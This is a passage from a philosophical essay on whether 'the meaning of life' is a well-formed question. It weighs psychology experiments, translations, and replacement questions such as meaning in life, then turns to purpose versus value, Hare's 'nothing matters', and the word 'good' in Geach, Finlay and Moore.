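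Ratner and colleagues then pooled their two results with the original four and still found a small effect overall, but the original studies accounted for it. They warn that one failed replication does not disprove an effect, but two of the researchers had already tried three looser versions of the tree study without success. FORRT's *Encounters With Objective Coherence and the Experience of Meaning in Life*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two failures, but both appear to be the work of Ratner and colleagues.

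The tree photographs are therefore weak evidence for anything about life's meaning, though Thomas cited them to support his theory in 2019, three years after the failed replication. Even a reliable effect would not have shown what "meaning" means, because something can affect how people rate their lives without being part of what the words in the question mean. Sunny weather, for example, might lead people to report more satisfying lives, but "satisfying" would not mean "sunny" as a result.

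*Connections From Kafka* (Proulx and Heine, 2009) tested how people behave after reading something that makes no sense. Forty psychology students in Canada read one of two stories about a country dentist. One was adapted from Kafka, with a plot that turns into non sequiturs and bizarre illustrations, and the other was conventional. The students then copied out 45 strings of letters, without knowing that rules governed the order of the letters. Finally, they ticked which of 60 new strings they thought followed the same pattern.

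Students who had read the Kafka story ticked more letter strings and were better at picking the right ones. Their correct choices outnumbered their mistakes by 12.2 on average, compared with 7.5 for the other group. In a second study, with 53 students, some wrote an argument that they had two different selves, and others that they had only one. Those who argued for two selves again did better on the letter strings, averaging 11.25 compared with 6.6.

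Proulx and Heine's explanation is that when something stops making sense, people look for patterns elsewhere. Thomas argues that this explanation works only if meaning is closely connected with intelligibility. But Proulx and Heine use "meaning" for any set of expected associations, including plans for a weekend barbecue. In a related experiment, an absurd Monty Python parody made people reaffirm their other beliefs only if they had been expecting a conventional story. Upset expectations can explain both results even if nobody was wondering about life. The letter task measured pattern-learning, and none of the results depended on what the students thought about life's meaning.

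Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Kafka experiment. The closest work is *Searching for answers in an uncertain world* (2018), by Randles, Benjamin and colleagues, including Heine. Across four studies, they found a small but consistent improvement in people's memory for lists of words or digits after similar "meaning threats", whereas the Kafka experiment tested the learning of hidden patterns. *Absurd Reality*, a student thesis from Middle Tennessee State University, used a Kafka story with 31 people and found no significant differences in how they judged pairs of words, but with so few participants it could easily have missed a real effect.

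### Sinn, sens and sentido

Thomas also has evidence from other languages. "The meaning of life" is *el sentido de la vida* in Spanish, *le sens de la vie* in French, *der Sinn des Lebens* in German and *il senso della vita* in Italian. All four phrases use a word for "sense". Thomas argues that if "meaning" had one use for words and another for life, translations of "the meaning of life" ought to reflect the difference. Since they use "sense", he thinks people who ask about life's meaning are asking how to make sense of life.

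Four European languages are a small sample, and they are not independent. The phrase spread from German to English in the nineteenth century, and writers in other languages could have borrowed it too. The wording in all four may come from a single choice of word by the German Romantics.

The words for "sense" also have meanings besides the one Thomas relies on. *Sens*, *sentido* and *senso* can all mean a direction, as on one-way street signs. In German, *hat keinen Sinn* often means that there is no point in doing something. The translations therefore fit purpose about as well as they fit sense-making. Finnish is more direct evidence against Thomas, because the usual phrase is *elämän tarkoitus*, and *tarkoitus* is also an ordinary word for a purpose or an intention.

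The comparison between languages is some evidence against the claim that the question misuses the English word "meaning", because speakers of several languages ask something similar using words with somewhat different ranges of use. But if those words are ambiguous between direction, point and intelligibility, translating the question doesn't make it less ambiguous.

### From what people ask to whether there is an answer

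In 2014 two psychologists published a review called "Life Is Pretty Meaningful". Jeffery and Shackelford (2015) replied that its findings are less compelling as confirmation that intrinsic meaning exists once readers distinguish intrinsic meaning from the feeling of meaning. "Questionable Measures Are Pretty Meaningless", a reply by Nicholas Brown and Paul Wong, criticized the measures behind the findings. Better questionnaires would answer Brown and Wong's objection but not Jeffery and Shackelford's, because even a perfect measure of how meaningful people find their lives would not show whether those lives have intrinsic meaning.

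St Quinton and Trafimow (2025), in *Meaning in life research*, draw attention to *auxiliary assumptions*, which connect a theory with what researchers measure. For example, using Pew's figures as evidence about the meaning of life requires assuming that people who ask about it want to know what they would find satisfying. That assumption may not always hold, since Tolstoy was already rich, famous and happily married when he asked.

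A more direct study would ask participants to imagine hearing the question in a church, in a biology class and at a funeral, and to say whether replies such as "To love one another" or "An asteroid wiped out the large dinosaurs" would count as answers, true or false. If nearly everyone agreed on which replies counted in the church, the question would probably be well-formed there, even if they disagreed about which answer was correct. If they could not agree about the funeral, a mourner who asked the question might need to say more. Such a study would show what people are asking but not, as Mawson would point out, which answer is correct. Nor would it show that a correct answer exists.

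## Replacing the question with another

If people who ask about the meaning of life can't say what they want to know, others may offer them a question that is easier to answer. A friend might say that the real question is what makes your own life worthwhile, or what human beings are for. "My daughters" could directly answer the first question but not the second. Replacing a question changes what counts as an answer, so someone who answers the new question can seem to have answered the original.

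### A test for replacements

We can check a replacement by asking whether the person who asked the old question would still have something to ask after the new one had been answered fully and correctly.

Suppose a friend of Tolstoy's replaces his question with "What makes your life meaningful?" and answers, "Your children and your garden." Tolstoy might agree that nothing in his life means more to him. But he has already asked what his children's education is for, and he can ask the same about the garden. He wanted a meaning that death would not destroy, so his friend has abandoned his question by naming only things that will die.

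A retired postman might ask what the meaning of life is during his first empty week at home. When his wife says "Your children and your garden", he phones his daughter and orders seed potatoes. He has nothing left to ask, so for him the new question captured what he meant by the old one. A student who hears the same reply might say, "No, I meant whether it matters that there are human beings at all." The reply has helped her say what she wants to know, though she still has no answer.

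A replacement *answers* the original question if a full answer to the replacement tells the asker everything they wanted to know. It *clarifies* the original if the asker still wants to know something and can now state it more precisely. It *abandons* the original if it leaves the asker's question just as it was. The same replacement can answer one person's question, clarify another's and abandon a third's.

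What is left over must be part of what the person was originally asking. Someone who learns that the capital of Peru is Lima may go on to ask how many people live there, but that is a new question. If any further curiosity counted, even a true, direct answer about life would probably fail, since Mawson thinks people find every answer to that question unsatisfying. It is also not enough for the person to stop asking. A hunting trip might have kept Tolstoy from asking his question for a week without answering it.

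### From life to lives

The most common replacement in recent philosophy is to ask about meaning *in* life. The philosopher Galen Strawson recommends it in *Just Live* (Dublin Review of Books, 2024). He writes that the original question always makes his mind go blank and that asking for life's point or purpose doesn't help, but that it does help to ask, as Susan Wolf does, what meaning in life is. Wolf says meaning "arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. On this view, a woman who loves restoring church organs has meaning in her life if the work is worth doing. She would have less if the work bored her, or if she spent her days counting blades of grass instead.

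Galen Strawson answers the old question first. He says that life has no meaning, and that this is something to celebrate, since any other answer would diminish life. According to Tartaglia (2015), in *Metz's Quest for the Holy Grail*, Nietzsche and Sartre also concluded that there was no meaning of life, and then asked how people could build up meaning in a world without God. Someone who takes the questions in this order has not dodged the old one, but needs to give a reason for thinking that life has no meaning.

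Galen Strawson's essay also shows how far the question of meaning in life can be from the question of the meaning of life. He tries out the idea that a life has meaning simply by being interesting. On that view, if Job's ingenious torments had gone on for ever, his life would have been full of meaning and also hellish. Strawson therefore doubts that knowing what meaning in life is would help with Socrates' question, "How should one live?"

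Tartaglia mainly objects to philosophers who present the new question as if it were the old one. He calls their subject *social meaning*, which people build up within their social lives. His target is Metz's book *Meaning in Life* (2013), which argues, roughly, that a life gains great meaning when a person uses their intelligence to engage positively with the fundamental conditions of human existence. Metz offers this theory to everyone who has ever asked him what the meaning of life is, adding "there you have it!"

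Tartaglia replies that Tolstoy had exceptional amounts of social meaning and still asked the question. He also points out that Douglas Adams's joke about 42 would be hard to understand if people only wanted to know how to get more out of their lives. In *The Real Question of the Meaning of Life* he imagines someone whose life feels meaningless going to a sensible friend. The friend might suggest a new hobby, a new partner or some charity work, and Tartaglia thinks this is obviously a different issue from the traditional question. He doesn't object to philosophers studying it, but he wants them to distinguish the two clearly. Otherwise, he says, people may take their use of the famous phrase for misleading advertising.

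Metz (2015) replies in *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism* that there are two legitimate questions, one about the human species and one about individual lives, and that he chose the second without meaning to disparage the first. He thinks Tartaglia conflates the distinction about whose life has meaning with the distinction about where that meaning comes from.

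| | The meaning comes from beyond the physical world | The meaning comes from within it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | God made human beings to look after creation | Human beings preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost |
| One person | A nun does what God asks of her | A doctor finds a cheaper treatment for malaria |

Tartaglia contrasts God's purpose for humanity with the doctor's kind of meaning and overlooks the nun's kind. Metz spends a third of his book on whether an individual's life needs God to be meaningful. He adds that meaning in life varies from person to person and from year to year, whereas everyone would share equally in a meaning that belonged to the whole species.

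This is a good defence of Metz's subject, but making it means conceding Tartaglia's main point. If the two questions are independent, answering the one about individuals does not answer the one about humanity, and "there you have it!" was a mistake or a joke. Tartaglia overstates his case when he says that only one question goes by this name, because the postman used the same words as Tolstoy but wanted something a sensible friend could provide.

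Brooke Alan Trisel thinks the new question might help answer the old one. Tartaglia (2017), in *Reply to Brooke Alan Trisel*, calls him very unusual among philosophers of meaning in life, because he neither confuses the two questions nor dismisses the older one. Trisel suspects that the meaningful lives of individuals could give life as a whole a meaning, but says that more work is needed to find out. His idea is promising for someone who wants to know whether it matters that human beings exist, since if a great many human lives matter, it presumably matters that there are people to live them. It is less promising for someone who wants to know what human beings are for, because what makes each person's life meaningful need not explain why there are human beings at all.

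### Purpose and value as replacements

Others keep the question about humanity but replace the word "meaning". Bertrand Russell, whom Metz quotes, thought the question made no sense "unless you assume a God", so he evidently took it to be about a creator's purpose. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argues against this replacement in an essay republished by Erraticus. He says that if we discovered we were cogs in a cosmic machine, as in Adams's novels, we would not have discovered the meaning of life, and our troubles would be unchanged. Similarly, he says that if human history turned out to be a sentence in an alien script, we would be curious about its message, but it would have no authority over us.

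Setiya is right about Tolstoy, who would have asked why he should care what the machine was for. But an answer to the purpose question would fully satisfy somebody who was only curious about why there are human beings.

Kai Nielsen's replacement, "What ends are worthy of attainment?", fits Tolstoy's case better. If friendship and knowledge were worth pursuing, he would have a reason to act. He could still ask what would remain of them after his death, so Nielsen's question clarifies Tolstoy's but does not fully answer it.

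### Carnap's requirements and Strawson's objection

Scientists often replace one concept with another, and few people mind. When astronomers found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, they had no agreed definition of a planet to decide whether it was the tenth. They adopted one that excluded both Eris and Pluto. Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement *explication*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, explication is needed only when a concept is not clear or exact enough for the purpose at hand.

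Carnap wanted a concept's replacement to be exact, fruitful, simple and similar to the original. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) explains these requirements with Carnap's own example, in which physicists replace the everyday idea of one thing being warmer than another with temperature. Carnap was writing about concepts, but his requirements also help when replacing questions.

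| Requirement | Temperature in place of warmth | Meaning in life in place of the meaning of life |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity: the new concept can do the old one's work in most cases | What feels warmer usually has a higher temperature | It works for someone deciding how to live, but not for someone wondering why there are human beings |
| Exactness: the new concept has explicit rules of use | Physicists define it with thermometers | Wolf offers a rule, but people disagree about what is objectively attractive |
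| Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people to state general truths | It appears in the laws of gases | It may help to explain what people gain from work, love and art |
| Simplicity | The rules and the laws are simple | Wolf's formula fits into a sentence |

Carnap meant the requirements as a guide, not a strict definition, and they can conflict. Philosophers have good reason to think that meaning in life is a fruitful idea. Metz hopes that a theory of it would help explain why a good marriage might be more desirable than a great one-night stand, what people lose in a consumer society, and what psychotherapists should aim at. But being fruitful doesn't make the idea any more similar to what Tolstoy asked about.

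P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that a scientific replacement for an everyday concept cannot solve a philosophical problem about that concept, and that offering one is "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder reconstructs the argument with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. The plate can't seem to be both, and neither person seems more mistaken than the other, so perhaps it is neither warm nor cold. If they talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that one of them has misjudged it. But they still don't know what was wrong with their reasoning about warmth. Strawson thought a philosopher has to find the mistake and explain why it looked right.

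Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use the knife. The philosopher Patrick Maher answered that the only reason nobody does is that the bacteriologist's problem was not about using the knife.

Tolstoy wasn't puzzled by the word "meaning", and he would have welcomed a better way to word his question. His only possible objection to "What makes your life meaningful?" is that it is about something else.

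Pinder points out that Strawson's objection to scientific concepts applies only when the new concept completely replaces the old one. People who keep both can learn from comparing them. Maher notes, for example, that trying to restate a sentence in exact terms often shows that the original was ambiguous or incomplete. The distinction between meaning *of* life and meaning *in* life has been useful in this way. A replacement question is therefore more likely to clarify the original if people keep the original too.

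### Whether the new question is any clearer

Philosophers who gave up the old question because it was unclear need the new one to be clearer. Tartaglia doubts that it is. He thinks people may use "a socially meaningful life" to mean one with a great impact, one with a good impact, one devoted to whatever the person values, or one shaped by whatever the person spends their time on. A television addict who loves television has a meaningful life in the third sense, and one who hates it still has a meaningful life in the fourth. Hitler's life was extremely meaningful in the first sense and not at all in the second. Tartaglia says that if philosophers can't agree on whether Hitler had a meaningful life, they have little hope of finding a single formula.

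Calhoun (2022), in *Theorizing About Meaning in Life*, notices that critics of these theories often make an unusual complaint. They say that a theory is really about something else, such as happy, excellent or authentic lives. Philosophers rarely say this about theories of right and wrong, and Calhoun thinks the reason is that moral philosophers agree much more about what a theory has to achieve:

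- They share a large stock of judgements about particular cases. There is no such agreement about whether doing jigsaw puzzles or admiring mountains is meaningful.
- They agree that people have to justify moral judgements to one another. It is unclear whether a life has to be meaningful to other people or only to the person living it.
- They know why they want correct moral judgements, which is to make fair demands on each other and to resist unfair ones. It is less clear why people need correct judgements about meaning.

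The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more hopeful view: most philosophers in the field agree on typical sources of meaning, which they sum up as "the good, the true, and the beautiful", and this gives them enough common ground to make progress. Calhoun suspects that the usual examples favour one kind of theory from the start. If a philosopher begins with Einstein and Mother Teresa, meaning will look like a contribution to something larger than oneself, whereas starting with an ordinary, affectionate family might lead to another conclusion.

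Calhoun suggests identifying meaningfulness by the problem it solves. Lawyers disagree about what the rule of law is, but they are all trying to work out how laws can rule instead of people. In her view, the shared problem for theories of meaningfulness is to find something to say on behalf of having a life at all, or of having the life we have had. A theory that deals with any part of that problem counts as a theory of meaningfulness, however incomplete it is.

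This answers the charge that Wolf's and Metz's theories are not about meaning in life. It does not answer Tartaglia's objection, because Calhoun sets aside the meaning of human life in general, though she says it would be unwise to dismiss it. But her advice to compare problems is also good advice for judging replacement questions, since asking "What makes your life meaningful?" solved the postman's problem but did not address Tolstoy's.

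Some philosophers want to change the subject again. In 2019 Metz asked whether they should, and described the standard view they were giving up, on which meaning belongs to human persons, lies mainly in their choices, and is highly valuable for its own sake. Wim de Muijnck, by contrast, holds that a sandwich is significant because it invites eating. Thomas accepts that gravity has a meaningful effect on us because it keeps us from floating into space.

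Metz objects that people try to make their children's lives more meaningful for the children's sake, but nobody would do anything for the sake of a sandwich. He recommends two definitions of "life's meaning", one that includes value and one that does not, so that philosophers with different interests don't talk past each other. He thinks the new approaches should supplement the standard one, not replace it.

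The recommendation is sensible, but it also supports Tartaglia. If philosophers should separate two senses of "meaning" to avoid confusion, they should separate two senses of "life" for the same reason. Metz's standard view also goes back only about forty years, and philosophers arrived at it partly by asking about individuals instead of humanity, which is the change Tartaglia complains about. Metz gives good reasons to keep the view as an account of individual lives, but they are no reason to think it answers Tolstoy's question.

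### Handing the question back

A blunter proposal is to stop asking about the meaning of life and ask instead, "What meanings have you given to your life?" This question is easier to answer. A woman can say that she has brought up two sons and learned the cello, and nobody is in a better position to know.

Tolstoy could have given a long and impressive answer to the new question without getting any closer to answering his own. The new question also assumes that lives get their meanings from the people who live them. Someone who puts it to Tolstoy is in effect telling him that there is no other kind of meaning, without giving him a reason to believe it. This corrective answer would be easier to examine if the person stated it openly.

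One argument for the proposal is that people who want life's meaning to come from outside only want somebody to tell them what to do, like dogs that are happiest when they obey. This may be true of some people, but their motives for asking don't show whether life has such a meaning. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep, so a collie that wondered what collies were for would be asking a good question with a true answer, even if it asked only because it wanted to obey. It could then ask whether it had any reason to care about sheep.

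Handing the question back does help a person who has been waiting for instructions. A young man who has put off every decision until he discovers what he is meant to do may realise that no one will tell him and that he can begin anyway. This changes what he does next, and it may be all he wanted to know.

### Explaining the question away

The most ambitious replacement is to ask why people ask what the meaning of life is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning, describes the method in *Wrong Questions*, on Read the Sequences. He calls a question *wrong* if nobody can answer it on its own terms. People can only *dissolve* such a question, by understanding what in their minds makes it seem like a question.

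Two people might argue about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in a deserted forest. One means vibrations in the air, and the other means an experience of hearing. No fact about the forest could show which one "sound" really means. Once they see this, they have nothing left to ask, so the dissolution passes the test.

Yudkowsky treats a question as suspect if you can't imagine any particular state of the world that would answer it. "What was the first thing Elizabeth I thought on the morning of her fortieth birthday?" is not a wrong question, because we can easily imagine answers even though we will never know the true one. His example of a harder case is "Why does anything exist at all?" He does not discuss the meaning of life, though others have recommended dissolving that question as soon as it comes up.

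By Yudkowsky's own standard, it would be too quick to dismiss the question as a wrong one. We can easily imagine a world in which a creator made human beings for a purpose, so the question is not a wrong one on that reading. It is harder to imagine what would make it true that human existence matters, but failing to imagine an answer is only a clue that a question is wrong, since people also get stuck on riddles that have answers. Yudkowsky also thinks dismissing a question isn't enough. He admits that he can't yet dissolve the question of why anything exists, and says that declaring that nothing exists would leave him as confused as before.

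Someone who wants to dissolve the question therefore has to explain what produces it. One explanation is that people want a story about their place in the world, above all among other people. Once they know who their allies and enemies are, and what they must do to keep their allies' support, their lives feel meaningful. This could explain why a man asks about the meaning of life after losing his church and most of his friends with it, but not why Tolstoy asked, since his place in Russian society was about as secure as anyone's.

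Even a correct explanation of why people ask the question would not show that the question is mistaken. Evolution may explain why people look for snakes in long grass, but sometimes there are snakes there. Perhaps people expect human life to have a purpose because they spend so much time among tools and other people's plans. If so, they would ask what human beings are for whether or not human beings had a purpose, so the explanation gives no reason to think they have none. The puzzle about the tree was different because the explanation identified the mistake of using "sound" in two senses at once.

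The same caution applies to explaining why a particular person asks the question. Tartaglia (2017), in *Reply to Damian Veal*, describes Veal's criticism as an investigation into why Tartaglia asks about the meaning of life when he doesn't think there is one. If Veal's diagnosis were right, it would explain why Tartaglia asks, but other people may ask for other reasons.

### A truth that would reconcile people to the world

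Setiya also begins with why people ask the question, but he uses their reasons to interpret it. He suggests looking less at the word "meaning" and more at the situations in which people feel driven to ask, such as when they face death, loss, suffering or injustice and cannot accept them. He thinks the meaning of life would then be a truth about us and the world that makes sense of the worst things in life. Anyone who knew this truth would see that despair is a mistake, and would be irrational not to accept life as it is.

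On this reading, many things that make people feel better, such as a meditation course that lowers their blood pressure, can't be the meaning of life. Setiya contrasts meditation for stress with Buddhist meditation, which aims to end suffering by showing people that there is no self. If there is no self, and if seeing this ought to reconcile anyone to life, that truth could be the meaning of life. Setiya doesn't say whether there is any such truth, only that there might be, with or without a god.

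Setiya's version of the question fits Tolstoy's case. If Tolstoy learned a truth that made it reasonable to accept his own death and everybody else's, he would have no reason left to despair, and his question would be answered. A well-formed question only has to settle what would count as an answer, and Setiya's does. This holds even if the result about Tolstoy is true by definition, since Setiya wouldn't count any truth that left Tolstoy with good reason to despair. Setiya also keeps the original words and explains what people in anguish mean by them, so they can tell him if he is wrong.

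Others may well object that Setiya has replaced the question with another. A cosmologist can calmly wonder what it is all for without feeling any despair that needs a cure. And if a demon had created human beings for sport, Setiya would have to deny that this was the meaning of life, because it would not reconcile anyone to anything.

There may also be no truth that should reconcile people to the world. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan says that he would hand back his ticket to a final harmony if it required the torture of one child. He grants that there may be an explanation but denies that he ought to accept the world because of it. If Ivan is right, the answer to Setiya's question is that there is no such truth.

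## Reasoning about purpose and value

What something is for and whether it is good are different questions. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan can therefore refuse to accept a child's suffering, even if it serves some purpose, without contradicting himself. People who argue from the meaning of life, or from its absence, often confuse purpose with value.

### Two senses of "purpose"

Kurt Baier distinguished two senses of "purpose" in his inaugural lecture at Canberra University College in 1957. A person *has* a purpose when they are trying to bring something about, like a woman who walks to the shop for milk. People *give* a thing a purpose when they make it or keep it for some use. Baier's example was a row of trees beside a farm. The farmer may have planted them as a windbreak, or they may simply have grown there. Saying the trees are not for anything does not criticize them.

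Saying that people act without any purpose of their own is usually a criticism. But Baier thought it insulting to ask what a person is *for*. Metz (2013), in *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect*, quotes Baier's example of someone at a garden party who asks a man in livery, "What is your purpose?" To ask this is to treat the man as a gadget or a slave, whose own aims count for little or nothing.

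Baier distinguishes the purpose a thing was made for from the purpose a person has in acting. A common mistake is to confuse the two and argue that since nobody made human beings for a purpose, nothing they do has a purpose. A man who learns that nobody designed the human race can still be trying to finish his roof.

Baier also argued that a morally perfect God would never give people a purpose, because doing so would degrade them. Metz replies that a customer who pays a barber for a haircut uses him as a means, but only one who demands it at gunpoint uses him *merely* as a means. A God who made people for a purpose but left them free to decline it would be like the paying customer.

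One difference is that the barber had a life before the customer walked in, whereas God would have created people for their purpose. But parents sometimes have a second child partly so that the first will have company, and few people think this wrongs the second child, as long as the parents also love it for its own sake. Baier was right that treating someone as having only a given purpose can be degrading, but a person can have both a given purpose and purposes of their own.

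### One purpose each, or one for everybody

The philosopher Sagid Salles defended Baier with a dilemma. If God gave everyone the same purpose, it would be unfair, because talent and upbringing would make the purpose easier for some people to achieve. If God gave each person a purpose suited to their circumstances, it would restrict them. Someone whom God intended to be a human rights lawyer could not find as much meaning in teaching or playing the piano. Metz answers that God could give everyone the same purpose, and the meaning in each life could depend on how much progress the person made given their abilities.

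Salles's dilemma depends on a distinction that people often miss, between "every life has a purpose" and "there is one purpose that every life has". If God made Ana to be a lawyer and Ben to be a pianist, and had a different plan for everybody else, each life would have a purpose but no purpose would belong to them all. If *Pxy* means that *y* is a purpose of the life *x*, the two statements are:

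∀*x* ∃*y* *Pxy* (every life has some purpose or other)

∃*y* ∀*x* *Pxy* (some single purpose belongs to every life)

If there is one purpose that everyone has, then everyone has a purpose, but the reverse doesn't follow. Everybody has a mother, for example, but no one person is everybody's mother. People make this mistake when they hear that everyone is here for a reason and start looking for a single reason that everyone shares. Shand avoids it because he holds that there are meanings of lives but no meaning of life.

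Critics have accused Aristotle of the same slip. He observes at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people do many things for the sake of something else. Craftsmen make bridles for riders, for example, and cavalry ride to help a general win. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on for ever.
2. Their desires would then be empty and futile.
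3. So there is something that they want for its own sake.
4. This is the highest good.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that even if every chain of reasons must stop somewhere, the chains need not all stop at the same place. For example, a doctor's reasons might end in health and a singer's in music. Aristotle's defenders reply that he says only what would follow *if* there were a single final end, and that he later argues that happiness is that end.

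The more modest conclusion, that each chain must stop, resembles Nagel's point that chains of reasons can end within life. But Aristotle's argument is about what people want, so it doesn't show that the things they ultimately want, such as a miser's money, are worth wanting.

### "Matters to whom?"

Hare (1972), in *Nothing Matters*, tells the story of a Swiss boy of about 18 who stayed with the Hares in Oxford. For a week he was cheerful and enthusiastic. Then one morning he asked for cigarettes, although he had not smoked before, and shut himself in his room. He came down only for meals, which he ate in silence. He had decided that nothing matters after reading Albert Camus's *L'Étranger*, one of the French books the Hares had put by his bed.

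When a student concluded that nothing matters, the moral philosopher Hare asked him what we use the word "matters" to do. As Michael Hauskeller explains Hare's argument in Daily Philosophy's *Nothing Matters. Or Does It?*, to say that something matters is to express concern about it. Concern is always somebody's, so we can always ask to whom the thing matters. If the student meant that nothing mattered to him, he was wrong, because he admitted that he cared about many things. Hare thought the student had mistaken mattering for something that things do, and had concluded that nothing matters because he could not see anything doing it.

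Hare reported that this ended the crisis. His question would help someone who has lost sight of what they care about. But the student may have known all along that he cared about things. Hauskeller imagines a man called Jack who says that nothing matters, and that this matters very much to him. Jack insists that it doesn't *really* matter what he cares about. When his friend Jill asks what he means, he says that in five billion years the sun will swallow the Earth and nothing we do will have made any difference. She replies that it makes a difference now, which confuses Jack.

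Jack gave up too soon, because he could have said that he wanted to know whether anything *deserves* his concern. If a man cares intensely about having exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, the number matters to him, but his friends can still ask whether it should. Hare himself seems to have needed this idea, since he advised people to learn to prize things whose true value is apparent only to those who have struggled to reach them. Hauskeller points out that if having value only meant having value *to* somebody, such things could not have a true value that people have yet to see.

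Hauskeller suggests that things can matter *for* people without mattering *to* them. Vitamin C mattered for sailors with scurvy long before anyone knew the vitamin existed. On this view, people can be wrong about what matters, but someone could still ask whether it matters that people do well.

Kahane (2016), in *If Nothing Matters*, compares three views of the student. Hare thought that the boy had misunderstood a word. Derek Parfit thought he had made a mistake about the world, because suffering, for example, really does matter, whatever anyone's attitude to it. The work of J. L. Mackie suggests a third possibility, that the boy was right:

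1. Nothing matters objectively, that is, independently of people's concerns.
2. For something to matter just is for it to matter objectively.
3. So nothing matters.

Parfit rejects the first premise, while philosophers who share Hare's view accept it but reject the second. Hare's question therefore removes the worry only if he is right about what "matters" means. This isn't obvious, because Jack's complaint makes sense to so many people. Hare answered the student if the student had merely lost his enthusiasm, but changed the subject if the student wanted to know whether anything deserved it.

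Kahane offers a consolation that works even if the student was right. If nothing matters, it doesn't matter that nothing matters, so nobody has any reason to despair about it, or to stay cheerful. But he thinks that people who sincerely *believed* that nothing matters would probably stop caring about many of the things they care about now. In his view, we should instead fear that people will come to believe in nihilism by mistake.

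### Good what, and good for what?

The word "good" can be incomplete too. Geach argues in *Good and Evil* that nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad so-and-so. Suppose you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together you know that it is a red car. You could not learn this way that it is a *good* car, because one of you would have to see that it was good without knowing what it was. "Small" is similar, since a small elephant is not a small animal.

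Geach adds that some nouns are too general to set a standard for "good". He thinks it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad *event*. The murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. If Geach is right, "Is it a good thing that there are human beings?" is also incomplete, since "thing" could stand for anything.

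The question "Is this a good way for a human being to act?" has a more definite noun, and it concerns everybody. People who don't want a car can ignore advice about good cars, but nobody can avoid choosing how to act. Geach finds this thought in Aristotle, who held that people aim to act well simply because they are human, whereas their other aims depend on who they are. Geach leaves open what makes a human act good.

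The philosopher Stephen Finlay thinks that what "good" needs is an end. "Umbrellas are good" normally means that using them is good for staying dry. In an art class it could mean that painting them is good for giving an impression of rain. Finlay (2020), in *A “Good” Explanation of Five Puzzles about Reasons*, defines the relation in terms of probability. If *p* is the thing in question, *e* the end and *b* the background information, then *p* is good for *e* when

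Pr(*e* | *p*, *b*) > Pr(*e* | not-*p*, *b*)

This means the end is more likely with *p* than without it. Suppose there is a 60% chance of rain, and an umbrella keeps a commuter dry nine times out of ten when it rains. Without an umbrella, she stays dry only if it doesn't rain, which has a probability of 0.40. With one, the probability of staying dry is 0.40 + (0.60 × 0.90) = 0.94, so taking it is good for staying dry. This verdict can change if the information or the end changes.

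| End | Background information | Chance with the umbrella | Chance without it | Is taking it good for the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying dry | 60% chance of rain | 0.94 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Staying dry | 60% chance of rain, and a gale that would wreck any umbrella | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |
| Catching the train | She would need five minutes to find the umbrella | 0.70 | 0.90 | No, it is bad for it |

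Finlay thinks that when people call something good without naming an end, they have in mind an end that stands out in the conversation, usually because the speaker, the listeners or the person under discussion wants it. This explains why people disagree about whether Hitler had any reason not to commit genocide. Someone thinking only of Hitler's ends may say he had none, while someone thinking of the innocent people he harmed will say that of course he did.

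On this account, nobody can say whether the existence of human beings is good without specifying a goal. It is good for the survival of symphonies, for example, but bad for the survival of rhinoceroses.

The formula doesn't show which ends are worth having. Every end, including genocide, is trivially good for itself, because the probability of *e* given *e* is 1 and the probability of *e* given not-*e* is 0. People can judge one end by another, as when they ask whether staying dry is good for their health, but Aristotle's point that they have to stop somewhere applies here too.

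People choosing an end can ask whether pursuing it would harm others, and whether they would still want it if they knew more. These checks are sensible and would change many people's minds. But a well-informed fanatic who didn't care about other people could still pass them, which is why some philosophers look for a kind of value that doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

### Whether some things are good in themselves

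G. E. Moore thought that some things are good even if they serve no further end. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he proposed to identify them by imagining each thing existing alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. Money obviously fails this test, but Moore thought that the enjoyment of friendship and of beautiful things passes. He also compared two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and judged that it would be better for the beautiful one to exist.

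Kahane (2013) notes in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* that even Moore thought the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible". W. D. Ross imagined a universe without any minds and could find nothing good in it. Moore and Ross thus disagreed about much the same imaginary case, and Moore's test provides no way to settle the disagreement. The test works better for pain, because it is hard to imagine a universe containing only a creature in agony and not think that this would be bad.

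Moore's test is also unsuitable for anything whose value depends on its surroundings. An ancient statue is more precious if no others like it survive. A district nurse's life matters partly because of her patients, and imagining her life existing alone removes them. Much of what people call meaningful depends on its surroundings in the same way.

Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) is about meaning in individual lives, not the ultimate meaning of human life. Wolf holds that a person's projects make their life meaningful only if the projects are worthwhile by a standard at least partly independent of that person. One of her reasons is that people sometimes realise that something they have pursued enthusiastically for years is empty. They think they were wrong about it, not merely that their tastes have changed.

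Evers (2017), in *Meaning in Life and the Metaphysics of Value*, doubts that this requires objective value, meaning value that doesn't depend on the standards or responses of individuals. He allows that a life spent counting bathroom tiles may be meaningless even if the person enjoys it, but that judgement concerns which activities are worthwhile and doesn't settle what their worth ultimately consists in. J. J. C. Smart, for example, was a utilitarian who thought moral judgements express attitudes. One can likewise dismiss tile-counting by standards that come from human beings.

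Evers has further doubts:

- People are very confident that Darwin and Einstein had meaningful lives. If meaning required objective value, they would have to be less confident, since Wolf herself admits that philosophers have not explained what objective value is.
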